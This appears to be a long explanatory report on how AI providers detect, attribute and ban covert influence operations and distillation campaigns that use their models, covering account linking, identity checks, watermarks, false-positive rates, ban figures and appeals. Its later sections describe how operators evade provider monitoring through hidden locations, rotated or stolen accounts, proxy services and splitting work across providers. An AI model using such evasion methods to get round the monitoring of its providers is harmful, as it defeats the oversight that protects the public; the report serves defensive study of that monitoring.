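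Resellers make it harder to link accounts to the same operator. The companies accused of distillation usually reached Claude through proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and sell access. Anthropic describes one service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. A card or address shared by such accounts may identify only the reseller, so the template is often better evidence of who wrote a request.

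The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, shows both this problem and the limits of a mass ban. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to attribute such traffic to an organisation so that it can act against everything the organisation uses, instead of banning accounts one at a time.

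Counts of an operator's accounts can change substantially as an investigation continues. *28 millions de requêtes, 25 000 comptes frauduleux* (Imperatrice, June 2026) reported Anthropic's figures for the Alibaba campaign as 25,000 accounts and 28 million requests. Anthropic's September report counts over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with more than 3,500 accounts active at the peak. It gives no new account total and doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures.

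Google has said less about its methods. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's own language. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time. Google says it disables the accounts and projects of those who misuse its models, but it does not explain how it decides which accounts and projects belong to the same operator.

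A provider can look for the same kinds of link between accounts in a small publishing operation, but it has to draw conclusions from fewer of them than in a campaign of this size. The operation may have no staff whose profiles match the metadata, and a hundred batches of headlines produce far fewer similarities between accounts than a hundred million exchanges.

### Identity checks

A provider can also ask customers who they are. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require verification before a customer can use certain products, features or models. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, official documents and accurate information about how it plans to use OpenAI's services. An individual shows a physical government-issued ID and may have to take a selfie.

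OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block those who try again. The rule was looser in April 2025, when OpenAI was preparing the system. Singh (2025) reported in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* that one document could verify one organisation every 90 days. At that rate, an operator with one passport could have verified 29 organisations in just under seven years (28 × 90 = 2,520 days). Under the present rule, the same operator would need 29 people willing to show their documents.

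However, OpenAI lets customers who fail the check keep their existing access. The check therefore controls access only to what OpenAI reserves for verified customers, and an operator who just needs a model to write headlines may never have to take it.

Anthropic can demand proof of identity after it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude or use from unsupported countries like China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that don't provide this proof. Most honest customers don't have to prove their identity, but the checks only cover accounts that already look suspicious. Anthropic describes them in its discussion of distillation and doesn't say whether it also uses them on suspected publishing operations.

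LKM was a real company, so it could probably have passed a business check. The provider would then have had a verified name to compare with any account opened after the ban. Checking one of the agency's clients would have revealed more, but the clients had no reason to open an account.

### Operators who return

"Stop News" is OpenAI's name for a Russian operation that ran fake news outlets aimed at Africa and Britain. OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 and found it using ChatGPT again the following year. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), the accounts appeared to belong to a marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for what looked like Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling.

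The operators published on websites that posed as the same outlets as before, and those names linked the new accounts to the earlier case. The mix of propaganda and ordinary advertising also matched what OpenAI had reported in 2024. OpenAI doesn't say what first led it to the new accounts.

Much of the rest had changed. The earlier operation had generated an unusual number of images with OpenAI's models, but the new accounts were rarely used to generate any. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, observed that the operation's use of AI-generated images had fallen drastically after reports by OpenAI and Meta. A detector based on the earlier volume of images would therefore have been poor at finding the new accounts.

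The operators now asked mostly for text, including scripts for short news videos. Typically, they pasted in a long Russian text and asked for a script, then a French translation, then hashtags and a description designed to rank well in searches. In the most elaborate cases, they split the Russian script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a video prompt for each one. Another provider's model then apparently made the videos. This sequence could serve as a new behavioural signature until the operators change it again.

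They gained little influence after returning. The main X account for Africa had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Related YouTube and TikTok channels, where an AI-generated newsreader presented the stories, did somewhat better. Each had about 1,900 followers, and one video reached 63,300 views. OpenAI found no sign that the media had cited these videos or that other people had shared them.

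OpenAI also lowered its assessment of the original operation from Category Three to Category Two on the Breakout Scale. It had counted several apparent partnerships with British websites as evidence of reach, but VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had used technical flaws to add articles to the sites without the owners' knowledge. Links between websites can therefore be deceptive, and an investigator who took these at face value would have wrongly linked British publishers to a Russian influence operation.

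## Evidence from outside the provider's systems

OpenAI could correct its rating of Stop News only because VIGINUM and other researchers had examined the British websites. A provider's own records don't show whether a partnership with a newspaper is real, who published an article or how many people read it.

A provider may not be able to tell from its own records that anything is wrong. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Much of that context lies outside the provider's systems.

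OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The requests resembled those any press office might make to publicise a think tank. The deception was on the institute's website, which OpenAI's models had not written. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI checked 36 articles published there under experts' profiles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere online. Fortune (2026) contacted one of the listed authors, who hadn't known that the site was using her name. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank.

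### Matching published text to stored replies

The most direct outside evidence is a published text that matches a reply in the provider's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an example, "Fish Food", its name for a content farm that probably originated in Russia. The farm wrote for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The farm's main user also generated batches of English comments, and OpenAI found many of them word for word on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

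In one case, the user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. So many matches from one batch can hardly be a coincidence, so the accounts must have had a common source of text, but different people may have run them. OpenAI couldn't establish how the text reached the accounts, which sometimes also posted material that its models hadn't generated. The same user had asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including a network of amplifiers, so some of the accounts may have belonged to suppliers.

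The most popular of the six tweets had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than whether AI had written the tweets. Follower counts don't explain the whole difference, because the large account got about one view for every four followers and the small one got about one for every fifteen.

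Exact matching fails if the operator edits the text, but small edits rarely hide its source. In "No Bell", a Russian operation aimed at Africa, a Ghanaian website published an article after someone had removed ChatGPT's em dashes, which left a garbled sentence. An investigator who compared short sequences of words would still find nearly all of them in both ChatGPT's output and the published article.

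A provider can compare a published article only with replies it has kept, so it may be unable to check an article found six months later.

### Tips from researchers

Outside tips can help a provider find an account and learn who is behind it. Anthropic first identified the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, was using Claude to produce daily material for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. The scripts and posts looked like the work of Central African journalists. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved. It had already reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

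Anthropic's records showed what outsiders couldn't see. The user had told Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories and to remove signs of AI writing. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operators scored employees' articles themselves, then asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. The user also forged government documents. When the user asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them, Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

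These requests were far more incriminating than a prompt for a news article, yet Anthropic says it began its review because of the tip. It doesn't say whether its classifiers had already flagged any of the requests.

Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence work. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America that also appeared to be connected to Politology, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). An investigator at either company would have had good reason to ask the other company about accounts, templates and front organisations.

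### Tips between companies

In the Kenya case, for example, OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its own platform, meaning that people it had acted against had returned. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordination in Kenya and found the user who requested batches of exactly 50 tweets. Anthropic doesn't say what information OpenAI passed on, or whether the user was also an OpenAI customer.

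The tip could not show what this user was doing on Claude, and Anthropic's evidence for that was in the user's own prompts. The user worked for retail brands under a marketing persona, "SHANKI" or "Elkins Marketer", which suggests a marketing business, and Anthropic notes that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers. But the retail work doesn't reveal who the political client was. Anthropic thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition and found no evidence of government involvement.

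Social media companies can supply evidence that no model provider has, such as who manages a page. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta. The user's posts had appeared on Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. Some of these pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One page, "Kenya Watchtower", used to be called "Farmtown5", so the operators probably bought it.

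Providers also share their own findings with other companies. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes Iranian accounts that wrote articles for five websites, some of which Microsoft had already exposed. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account in the case had Iranian connections.

Sharing helps less when an operator uses a model that no provider monitors. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, but its own models didn't appear to have made them. The user's reports mentioned Chinese models running on the organisation's own machines, so no outside company would have had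 a record of the prompts.

### How Anthropic's nine influence cases began

Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases, those in Kenya and the Central African Republic, began with tips, and the other seven began internally. Anthropic credits "internal detections" for only two of the seven, the Malaysian election platform and the four accounts that fed Russian state media. It attributes the other five to "investigations", a word that could cover an automated alert, an analyst's search or a lead from a newspaper.

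The French agency LKM is one of those five, although the signs of coordination that Anthropic describes in its case came from published articles. Outside evidence may therefore have played a larger part than we would infer from the two tips alone. We also cannot treat seven out of nine as a detection rate, because nobody knows how many operations both Anthropic and its informants missed.

### Tracing invented authors

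Investigators can use an invented author's name to find articles that don't match anything in the provider's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian operation called "Bogus Bylines". Its operators offered articles to small and medium-sized publications under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets.

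*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) explains how the operators prepared the articles. They gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess the draft against a publication's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, which the operators could approve before requesting a covering email to the editor. Freelance writers use a model in much the same way, but here one customer did this for seven authors, most of whom claimed to be American, and gave the instructions in Persian.

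OpenAI found the supposed authors' names in the records, and searching for them could then turn up articles and profiles elsewhere. One, Ervin B. Hoskins, described himself as an American freelancer, but transparency information on his social media accounts indicated activity from Iran. Another, Michael Harrison, had already surfaced in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

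Iran Journal also reports that OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August, but the latest article it found dates from October. Editors may have taken weeks to publish an earlier submission, another site may have republished an old piece, or the operators may have continued without ChatGPT. In any case, the names remained useful to investigators after the bans, when OpenAI could no longer see the articles being drafted.

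Checking the claims in an author's biography can give better evidence that the author is invented than a scant online presence, which some real authors also have. "Dr Manuel Godsin", the name on many of No Bell's articles, supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found nothing by him in Norway's national research archive or the university's library. The photograph presented as his also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name and no credible evidence that he existed. ChatGPT may not have written all 53, since an operation can use the same name for articles from several sources.

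### Measuring reach with the Breakout Scale

Anthropic and OpenAI use the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which is based on how many communities and platforms an operation's content reaches and whether the news media or public figures take it up. The scale doesn't measure whether the content changed anyone's mind.

| Category | What it means | Anthropic's cases, September 2026 | Examples from OpenAI |
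|---|---|---|---|
| One | Content stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan tweets | Storm-2035's tweets in 2025 |
| Two | Several platforms, but no sign that real people spread it widely | LKM; Malaysian platform; the "Viktor" agent | Bogus Bylines' comments; Stop News |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Bangladeshi videos; Iranian state bodies; the UAE's "Deadshot" | Fish Food |
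| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Central African radio | Bogus Bylines' articles; No Bell |
| Five | Prominent people amplify or respond to it | None | Dark Clark |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None | None |

Anthropic did not rate the accounts that fed Russian state media. OpenAI (2025) illustrates Category One with tweets that typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

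A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category Three even though its tweet got 150,000 views, and No Bell at the low end of Category Four because African news sites published its articles. Companies also have some discretion in choosing a category. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three, but they might also fit OpenAI's description of Category Two.

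Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has placed in Category Five. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In one, they claimed to have sent schools in Peru a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. A Polish news report then prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who said they supported Bandera.

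OpenAI needed those press reports because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bogus Bylines exaggerated its success more subtly. When it reported on its comments, it counted the views of the posts they appeared under, so a comment that nobody read looked successful if the post was popular.

### Why most operations reached few people

Anthropic says most of the influence content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that in several cases it acted before the operation could build an audience. Early action plausibly explains the low engagement in Malaysia, where the operators registered their fake news site's domain only in May 2026. It is a less convincing explanation for LKM, because the agency had already published so much.

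Weak content is another possible reason. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Graphika, which studies online networks, finds that some AI-enabled operations rely mainly on mass-produced, low-quality material that gets little engagement. But the Fish Food tweets came from a single prompt and had very different results, so distribution must matter too.

Bogus Bylines' articles reached Category Four, but its comments reached only Category Two. How early OpenAI caught the operation can hardly explain that difference, because the same operation produced both. One of the outlets that carried the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, whereas the comments typically received a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30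 covert operations it has exposed. Those that get into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

Quality probably matters more when an editor decides what to publish. A Hoskins column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly, through a service that had supplied the paper for years. Mina reports that the publisher found the column thoughtful and did not check who the author was because he trusted the service. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to produce language that sounded so authentic.

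Selective reporting is harder to rule out. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so the published operations may be larger than average. But an operation that hides well may reach more people and escape detection. The ratings also cover only the content that investigators find. Poor distribution is the best-supported explanation for the low reach of published operations, but we can't assume that undetected operations are also poorly distributed.

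### Watermarks and AI-text detectors

A watermark would let a provider recognise its model's text without having stored it. In one well-known design, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into two halves before the model chooses each new word. The model slightly favours one half, known as the green list. Anyone with the key can count the green words, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

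Suppose 70% of the words in watermarked text are green. A 200-word article would contain 140 green words, and the chance of finding at least that many in unmarked text is less than 1 in 10 million. A 40-word tweet would contain 28, and about 1 in 120 unmarked tweets would have at least that many by chance. A provider that checked a million human-written tweets would wrongly flag more than 8,000 of them.

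Editing weakens the signal. If someone rewrites enough of the article that half its words are no longer biased toward green, the expected number of green words falls from 140 to 120, a count that about 1 in 350 unmarked articles would reach by chance. Removing a few em-dashes would make little difference, but translation replaces every word and should destroy the watermark.

Google began watermarking text from its Gemini app in 2024, using its own method, SynthID. OpenAI said the same year that it had developed a text watermark but had not released it, and that translating the text or rewording it with another model could defeat the watermark. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Anthropic doesn't cite a watermark as evidence in any of its nine influence cases.

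AI-text detectors work without a watermark key, estimating from a passage's style whether a model wrote it. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. In 2024, Naushad UzZaman, co-founder of the security company Blackbird.AI, said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that no reliable detector existed, and cited students punished over false results. His remark is too old to show how well current detectors work.

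Even a perfect detector would prove only that a model wrote a text, and many honest companies use models to write product descriptions. It could also miss deception that relies on human writing. Dark Clark ran a fake research centre in Latin America, where local employees did much of the research without knowing that they worked for Russians. The detector could have missed their reports, as well as an old academic article that the Burke Institute copied and credited to the wrong professor.

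## From suspicion to ban, and the cost of mistakes

A matching tweet or an invented author can convince an investigator that something is wrong, but the provider still has to decide which accounts, if any, to close. It can misjudge what the traffic was for, or punish a whole company for something one employee did.

### The steps from flag to ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process from suspicion to ban in unusual detail, though it is about users who might be planning violence. Suppose OpenAI took the same steps with a customer running forty fake town newspapers. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, would flag the account or one of its conversations. Trained staff would then read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and review the account's behavior over time. They could dismiss the flag, send the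 case for closer review or find a violation. If the violation justified a ban, OpenAI would aim to cut off access immediately. It might also ban the customer's other accounts and try to stop the customer from opening new ones.

OpenAI promises less for violations in general. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), it says only that people "may" review flagged content. In a filing under EU rules for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that counted each account's violations, sent warnings and could end access after repeated misuse. Staff had "typically" reviewed the individual violations that led to a closure. A person therefore probably looks at most cases at some stage, but OpenAI doesn't promise that a person approves every ban.

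Anthropic takes no automatic action on Clio's clusters alone. According to its threat report, after investigators found an account in the Malaysian case, Anthropic used the indicators it had recovered to map the rest of the operation. It banned accounts in all nine influence cases, and in three of them (LKM, Kenya and the Central African Republic) it also removed the organisation it described as being behind the activity or associated with it.

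Anthropic removed the "organization" in Kenya although it hadn't identified the body responsible for the campaign. The word probably refers to a customer's shared workspace in Anthropic's systems, which can contain many users. Banning a workspace shuts out all its users, but it doesn't necessarily stop the people behind it from signing up again under another name.

After a ban, Anthropic may also build ways to detect the operation's patterns of behaviour and share indicators with other companies. For LKM, it published a sample of the fake newsrooms' web addresses and X accounts, and it offers the full list separately.

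Neither company publishes the score at which a flag goes to human review, how reviewers decide that two accounts belong to the same user, or how much proof a ban requires. They also describe no procedure for withdrawing an indicator after a successful appeal, so a mistake could still affect the customer at other companies.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When forbidden publishing operations are rare, even a very accurate test can flag more honest customers than operations. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 1,000,000 customers, 100 of whom run such operations, and that an automated test catches 90% of the operations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest customers. The test would flag 90 operations and about 1,000 honest customers (0.001 × 999,900), so only about 8% of its flags would be correct (90 ÷ 1,090).

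The provider then applies a second test to everyone the first one flagged. This test also catches 90% of operations, but it wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. If the two tests are independent, 81 operations and 10 honest customers remain, and 89% of the flags are right. However, the two tests together miss 19 of the 100 operations.

| Illustrative case | Operations flagged | Honest customers flagged | Flags that are right |
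|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Both tests, independent | 81 | about 10 | 89% |
| Both tests, sharing half their mistakes | 81 | about 500 | 14% |

Independence here means that honest customers who failed the first test are no more likely than other honest customers to fail the second. Real signals are seldom independent. If the first test looks for a rigid template and the second for requests at regular times, a company that generates weather forecasts every night will fail both, because a scheduled program causes both patterns. In the last row of the table, the second test wrongly flags half of the honest customers that the first one flagged, and roughly six in seven of the customers who fail both tests are honest.

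A human reviewer isn't fully independent of the software either, because the reviewer reads the prompts that triggered the flag and knows that they triggered it. Checking a different kind of evidence helps more, such as whether a site's reporters exist. Running a program on a schedule might explain the flag, but it wouldn't explain why a publisher invented staff. Confirmation from another company can be circular. If one provider bans a customer because of another provider's indicator, and the other provider then treats the ban as confirmation, both are relying on the same finding.

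The result also depends on which customers the provider checks. Suppose a tip narrows the search to 1,000 customers, including all 100 operations. The first test alone would flag 90 operations and about one honest customer, so 99% of its flags would be right. A provider can therefore reasonably trust a signature much more when it checks accounts linked to a known operator than when it scans all its customers.

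### What the ban figures count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The older figures below come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
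|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic does not explain why. It may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. It may also have changed what it counts. In August 2025, the text beside the figures mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, but later versions also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported countries.

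The number of reversals doesn't show how often Anthropic bans customers by mistake, because fewer than 4% of bans in the latest period led to an appeal. If every wrongly banned customer had appealed and won, Anthropic would have made 42,000 mistakes, or about 0.4% of its bans. If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate that Anthropic reversed appealed ones, it would have made about 1.2 million. The lower figure is almost certainly too low, since some people give up or open another account. The higher one is probably too high, because someone who loses a thousand disposable accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban.

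The figures don't show how many bans concerned publishing. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban, which is unrelated to what the customer wrote. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents.

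The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of operators. Anthropic gives account numbers for all of its nine influence cases except "Viktor". The other eight involved 41 accounts in total, 29 of which belonged to one person in Gaibandha. Banning the proxy service with more than 20,000 accounts would have added nearly 500 times that number to the total.

OpenAI and Google offer no close equivalent. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives numbers for government requests and child-safety reports, but no total for banned accounts. In its EU filings, the company counts actions instead of accounts. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that several actions over one piece of content count separately, and that warnings count as suspensions. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 covers the services the EU had designated as very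 large, which didn't include Gemini.

### Businesses banned by mistake

On 17 April 2026, Pato Molina, an executive at the Argentine financial technology company Belo, complained on X that Anthropic had closed all of the company's accounts, more than 60 of them. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the email Belo received, in which Anthropic said that its automated systems had found a "high volume of signals" that broke its Usage Policy and that its team had reviewed them. The email didn't specify the rule or the conduct.

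Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo got its access back after 15 hours and a public outcry. Molina wrote that the ban had apparently been a false positive. Outsiders can't tell whether Belo's appeal or the publicity caused the reversal. If the email was accurate, Belo failed both an automated test and a human review. We would expect this to happen sometimes when the human review relies on the same evidence as the automated test.

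An anonymous employee of an agricultural technology company, writing as alpinisme in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, describes a similar ban, though nobody has confirmed it. The employee says that about 70 colleagues woke up to suspension emails. Each email invited its recipient to appeal personally, so the employee first searched their own recent activity for a cause. Colleagues realised that Anthropic had banned the whole organisation only when they compared notes. The company's administrators had received no warning, and a day later they were still waiting for an answer to their appeal.

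Some wrongful bans result from faults in a provider's systems rather than suspicion of the customer. On 5 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", according to company status updates reproduced in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). OpenAI declared the services recovered in under three hours. But in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that appeals were being rejected without explanation after a bug of this kind. The person who replied acknowledged the incorrect deactivations and asked anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. Anthropic has also admitted to mistaken automatic bans, when it acted against third-party agent software in January.

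These cases show what a publisher would lose in a ban, though none of them involved one. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other tools. The company that publishes forecasts for 2,000 towns would have nothing to publish the next morning unless its software could switch to another model. An operator with 29 accounts loses very little when a provider closes one. Honest customers tend to lose more, because they usually have one account in their own name and have built their work around it.

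Asking customers for an explanation before suspending them, as Microsoft and AWS sometimes do, would spare some honest ones. But a warning also gives a dishonest operator time to publish more and move to another provider. That risk seems acceptable when the operator is publishing gardening articles, but it is harder to accept with political articles a week before an election.

After a ban, customers mostly depend on the provider's appeals process. Anthropic's customers have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and people with personal accounts can still export their data. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs and any relevant context. It says it "may" tell customers the details of its decision and the reasons for it, but doesn't commit to doing so. A customer who doesn't know what the accusation is can do little more than describe the business and hope that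 this addresses it.

### What EU law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some users stronger rights. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give specific reasons when they suspend or close an account over content that is illegal or breaks their terms. Under Article 20, online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and can't decide them by automated means alone. Article 21 lets these platforms' users take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding.

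The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints under the Act. Anthropic's latest reversal rate is 11%, but the two rates aren't comparable because the Commission's includes decisions about individual posts as well as whole accounts.

A customer who runs a pipeline through an API probably gains little from these rights. OpenAI's EU report covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the Sora video generator, but not the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some features of Claude.ai as covered by the Act. These are the companies' own readings of the law, and a court might disagree.

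Article 17 also has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". A service that mistakes an honest content farm for a spammer may therefore believe it owes the owner no explanation, leaving the owner with less information to challenge the mistake.

The Act will soon apply more strictly to ChatGPT. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August and that it must comply by January 2027. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT search. The extra duties mainly concern independent audits and risks to society. They don't create a right of appeal for API customers, and the Act wouldn't have helped a customer in Argentina anyway.

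### How far to trust the threat reports

When a provider announces that it has banned an influence operation, readers usually can't see the prompts it relied on. The main evidence Anthropic describes for linking "Deadshot" to Emirati officials is a file naming them as recipients, but a consultant hoping to win a contract might have written the same thing. Anthropic may well have better evidence, but it hasn't published enough for anyone else to judge. It does say how confident it is in some of its conclusions. For example, it has only low confidence that a contractor, rather than a Chinese state security body, ran an operation to recruit Uyghurs in Syria.

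Outsiders can check the part of an operation that reached the public, and they have sometimes corrected a provider, as VIGINUM and others did over Stop News. Outside evidence can also support a provider's findings. In one surveillance case, Anthropic found a customer building a product that closely matched one the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023 from a leaked brochure.

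Providers can also check each other's work. OpenAI used Anthropic's 2025 report on the service with a hundred fake personas to link that service to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The two findings aren't fully independent, since OpenAI had read Anthropic's report first. But OpenAI also had its own records of the actor, so its finding is better support than agreement from a company that had seen only Anthropic's indicators.

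Because Anthropic selects its most notable cases, they also can't show how common each kind of operation is. One well-documented case is enough to establish that somebody has used a model in a certain way. But advertising or marketing firms don't necessarily run about a fifth of all influence operations just because they were behind two of the nine influence cases. The selection may also favour careless operators, because a program called "fake_news_3.py" makes a clearer story than a neutral template and a shell company.

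Every case in the report ended with Anthropic disrupting the activity. Without knowing how many investigations cleared the customer, readers can't judge how often suspicion turns out to be wrong.

Providers have given some reasons for withholding details. Anthropic's researchers kept their summariser's instructions secret to make attacks on it harder. OpenAI cites privacy and security when it limits even its own reviewers' access to conversations, and publishing those conversations would expose far more. Disclosure could also realistically help operators avoid detection. OpenAI found a scam network removing em dashes from its text after months of public discussion of them as a sign of AI writing.

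These are good reasons not to publish templates, thresholds or whole conversations, but they don't justify leaving out totals. A provider could report how many accounts it banned for running fake news sites, and how many flagged customers its reviewers cleared, without revealing a signature or naming anyone.

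## How operators avoid detection

Operators can learn a good deal about a provider's detection from each refusal and account closure, even without seeing its templates or thresholds. Most known methods of avoiding detection are cheap, but each hides only part of the evidence.

### Hidden locations

Customers can hide their country with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers. Neither proves much, because many honest companies also route their staff's connections through virtual private networks.

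These disguises don't hide how people write or when they work. OpenAI banned a few accounts that drafted emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consulting company. The users hid their location, but they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China rather than the traditional ones typically used in Hong Kong. They were also mostly active during mainland office hours, though this is weaker evidence because Hong Kong is in the same time zone. OpenAI concluded only that the accounts "likely" came from China.

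In Anthropic's Iranian cases, users who had hidden their country still worked on documents with their institutions' branding in the footer. To avoid revealing who they are, staff would have to work at odd hours, write in a second language and never mention their employer, which is hard for an office that produces propaganda all day.

### Rotated, resold and stolen accounts

Spreading the work over many accounts, as the operator in Gaibandha did with 29, hides how much one operator produces and reduces the loss from each ban. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that some hacking groups use software to register accounts automatically and pass verification. Abusing free trials this way can also save them money. But if the operator loads the same templates into each new account, the provider can still compare the templates across accounts.

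Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that proxy services that pool accounts, often with several providers, can also mask individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring. The operator has to trust the proxy service with every prompt. Providers can still see the service's network infrastructure, and Google recommends that they use it as a signal.

Someone using a stolen API key appears to the provider as the honest customer it was stolen from, who also gets the bill. According to Anthropic, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider can still see the requests and may notice a sudden change in their content, such as a dentist's booking assistant starting to write about Congolese mining. A stolen key would be a poor choice for running a daily news site because the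 owner could cancel it at any moment, and Anthropic's influence cases don't describe any use of stolen keys.

### Work split between companies

If an operator uses one company's model for text and another's for pictures, neither company sees the whole product. The user behind No Bell, the Russian operation aimed at Africa, asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. Another time, the user had ChatGPT alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made, and the result became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. OpenAI could see that the user was splitting the work between models because the user's requests revealed it.

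Splitting the work across providers takes effort, since a person or program has to move material from one service to the next. It also gives a second provider a chance to notice the operation.

### Refused requests and the Malaysian election platform

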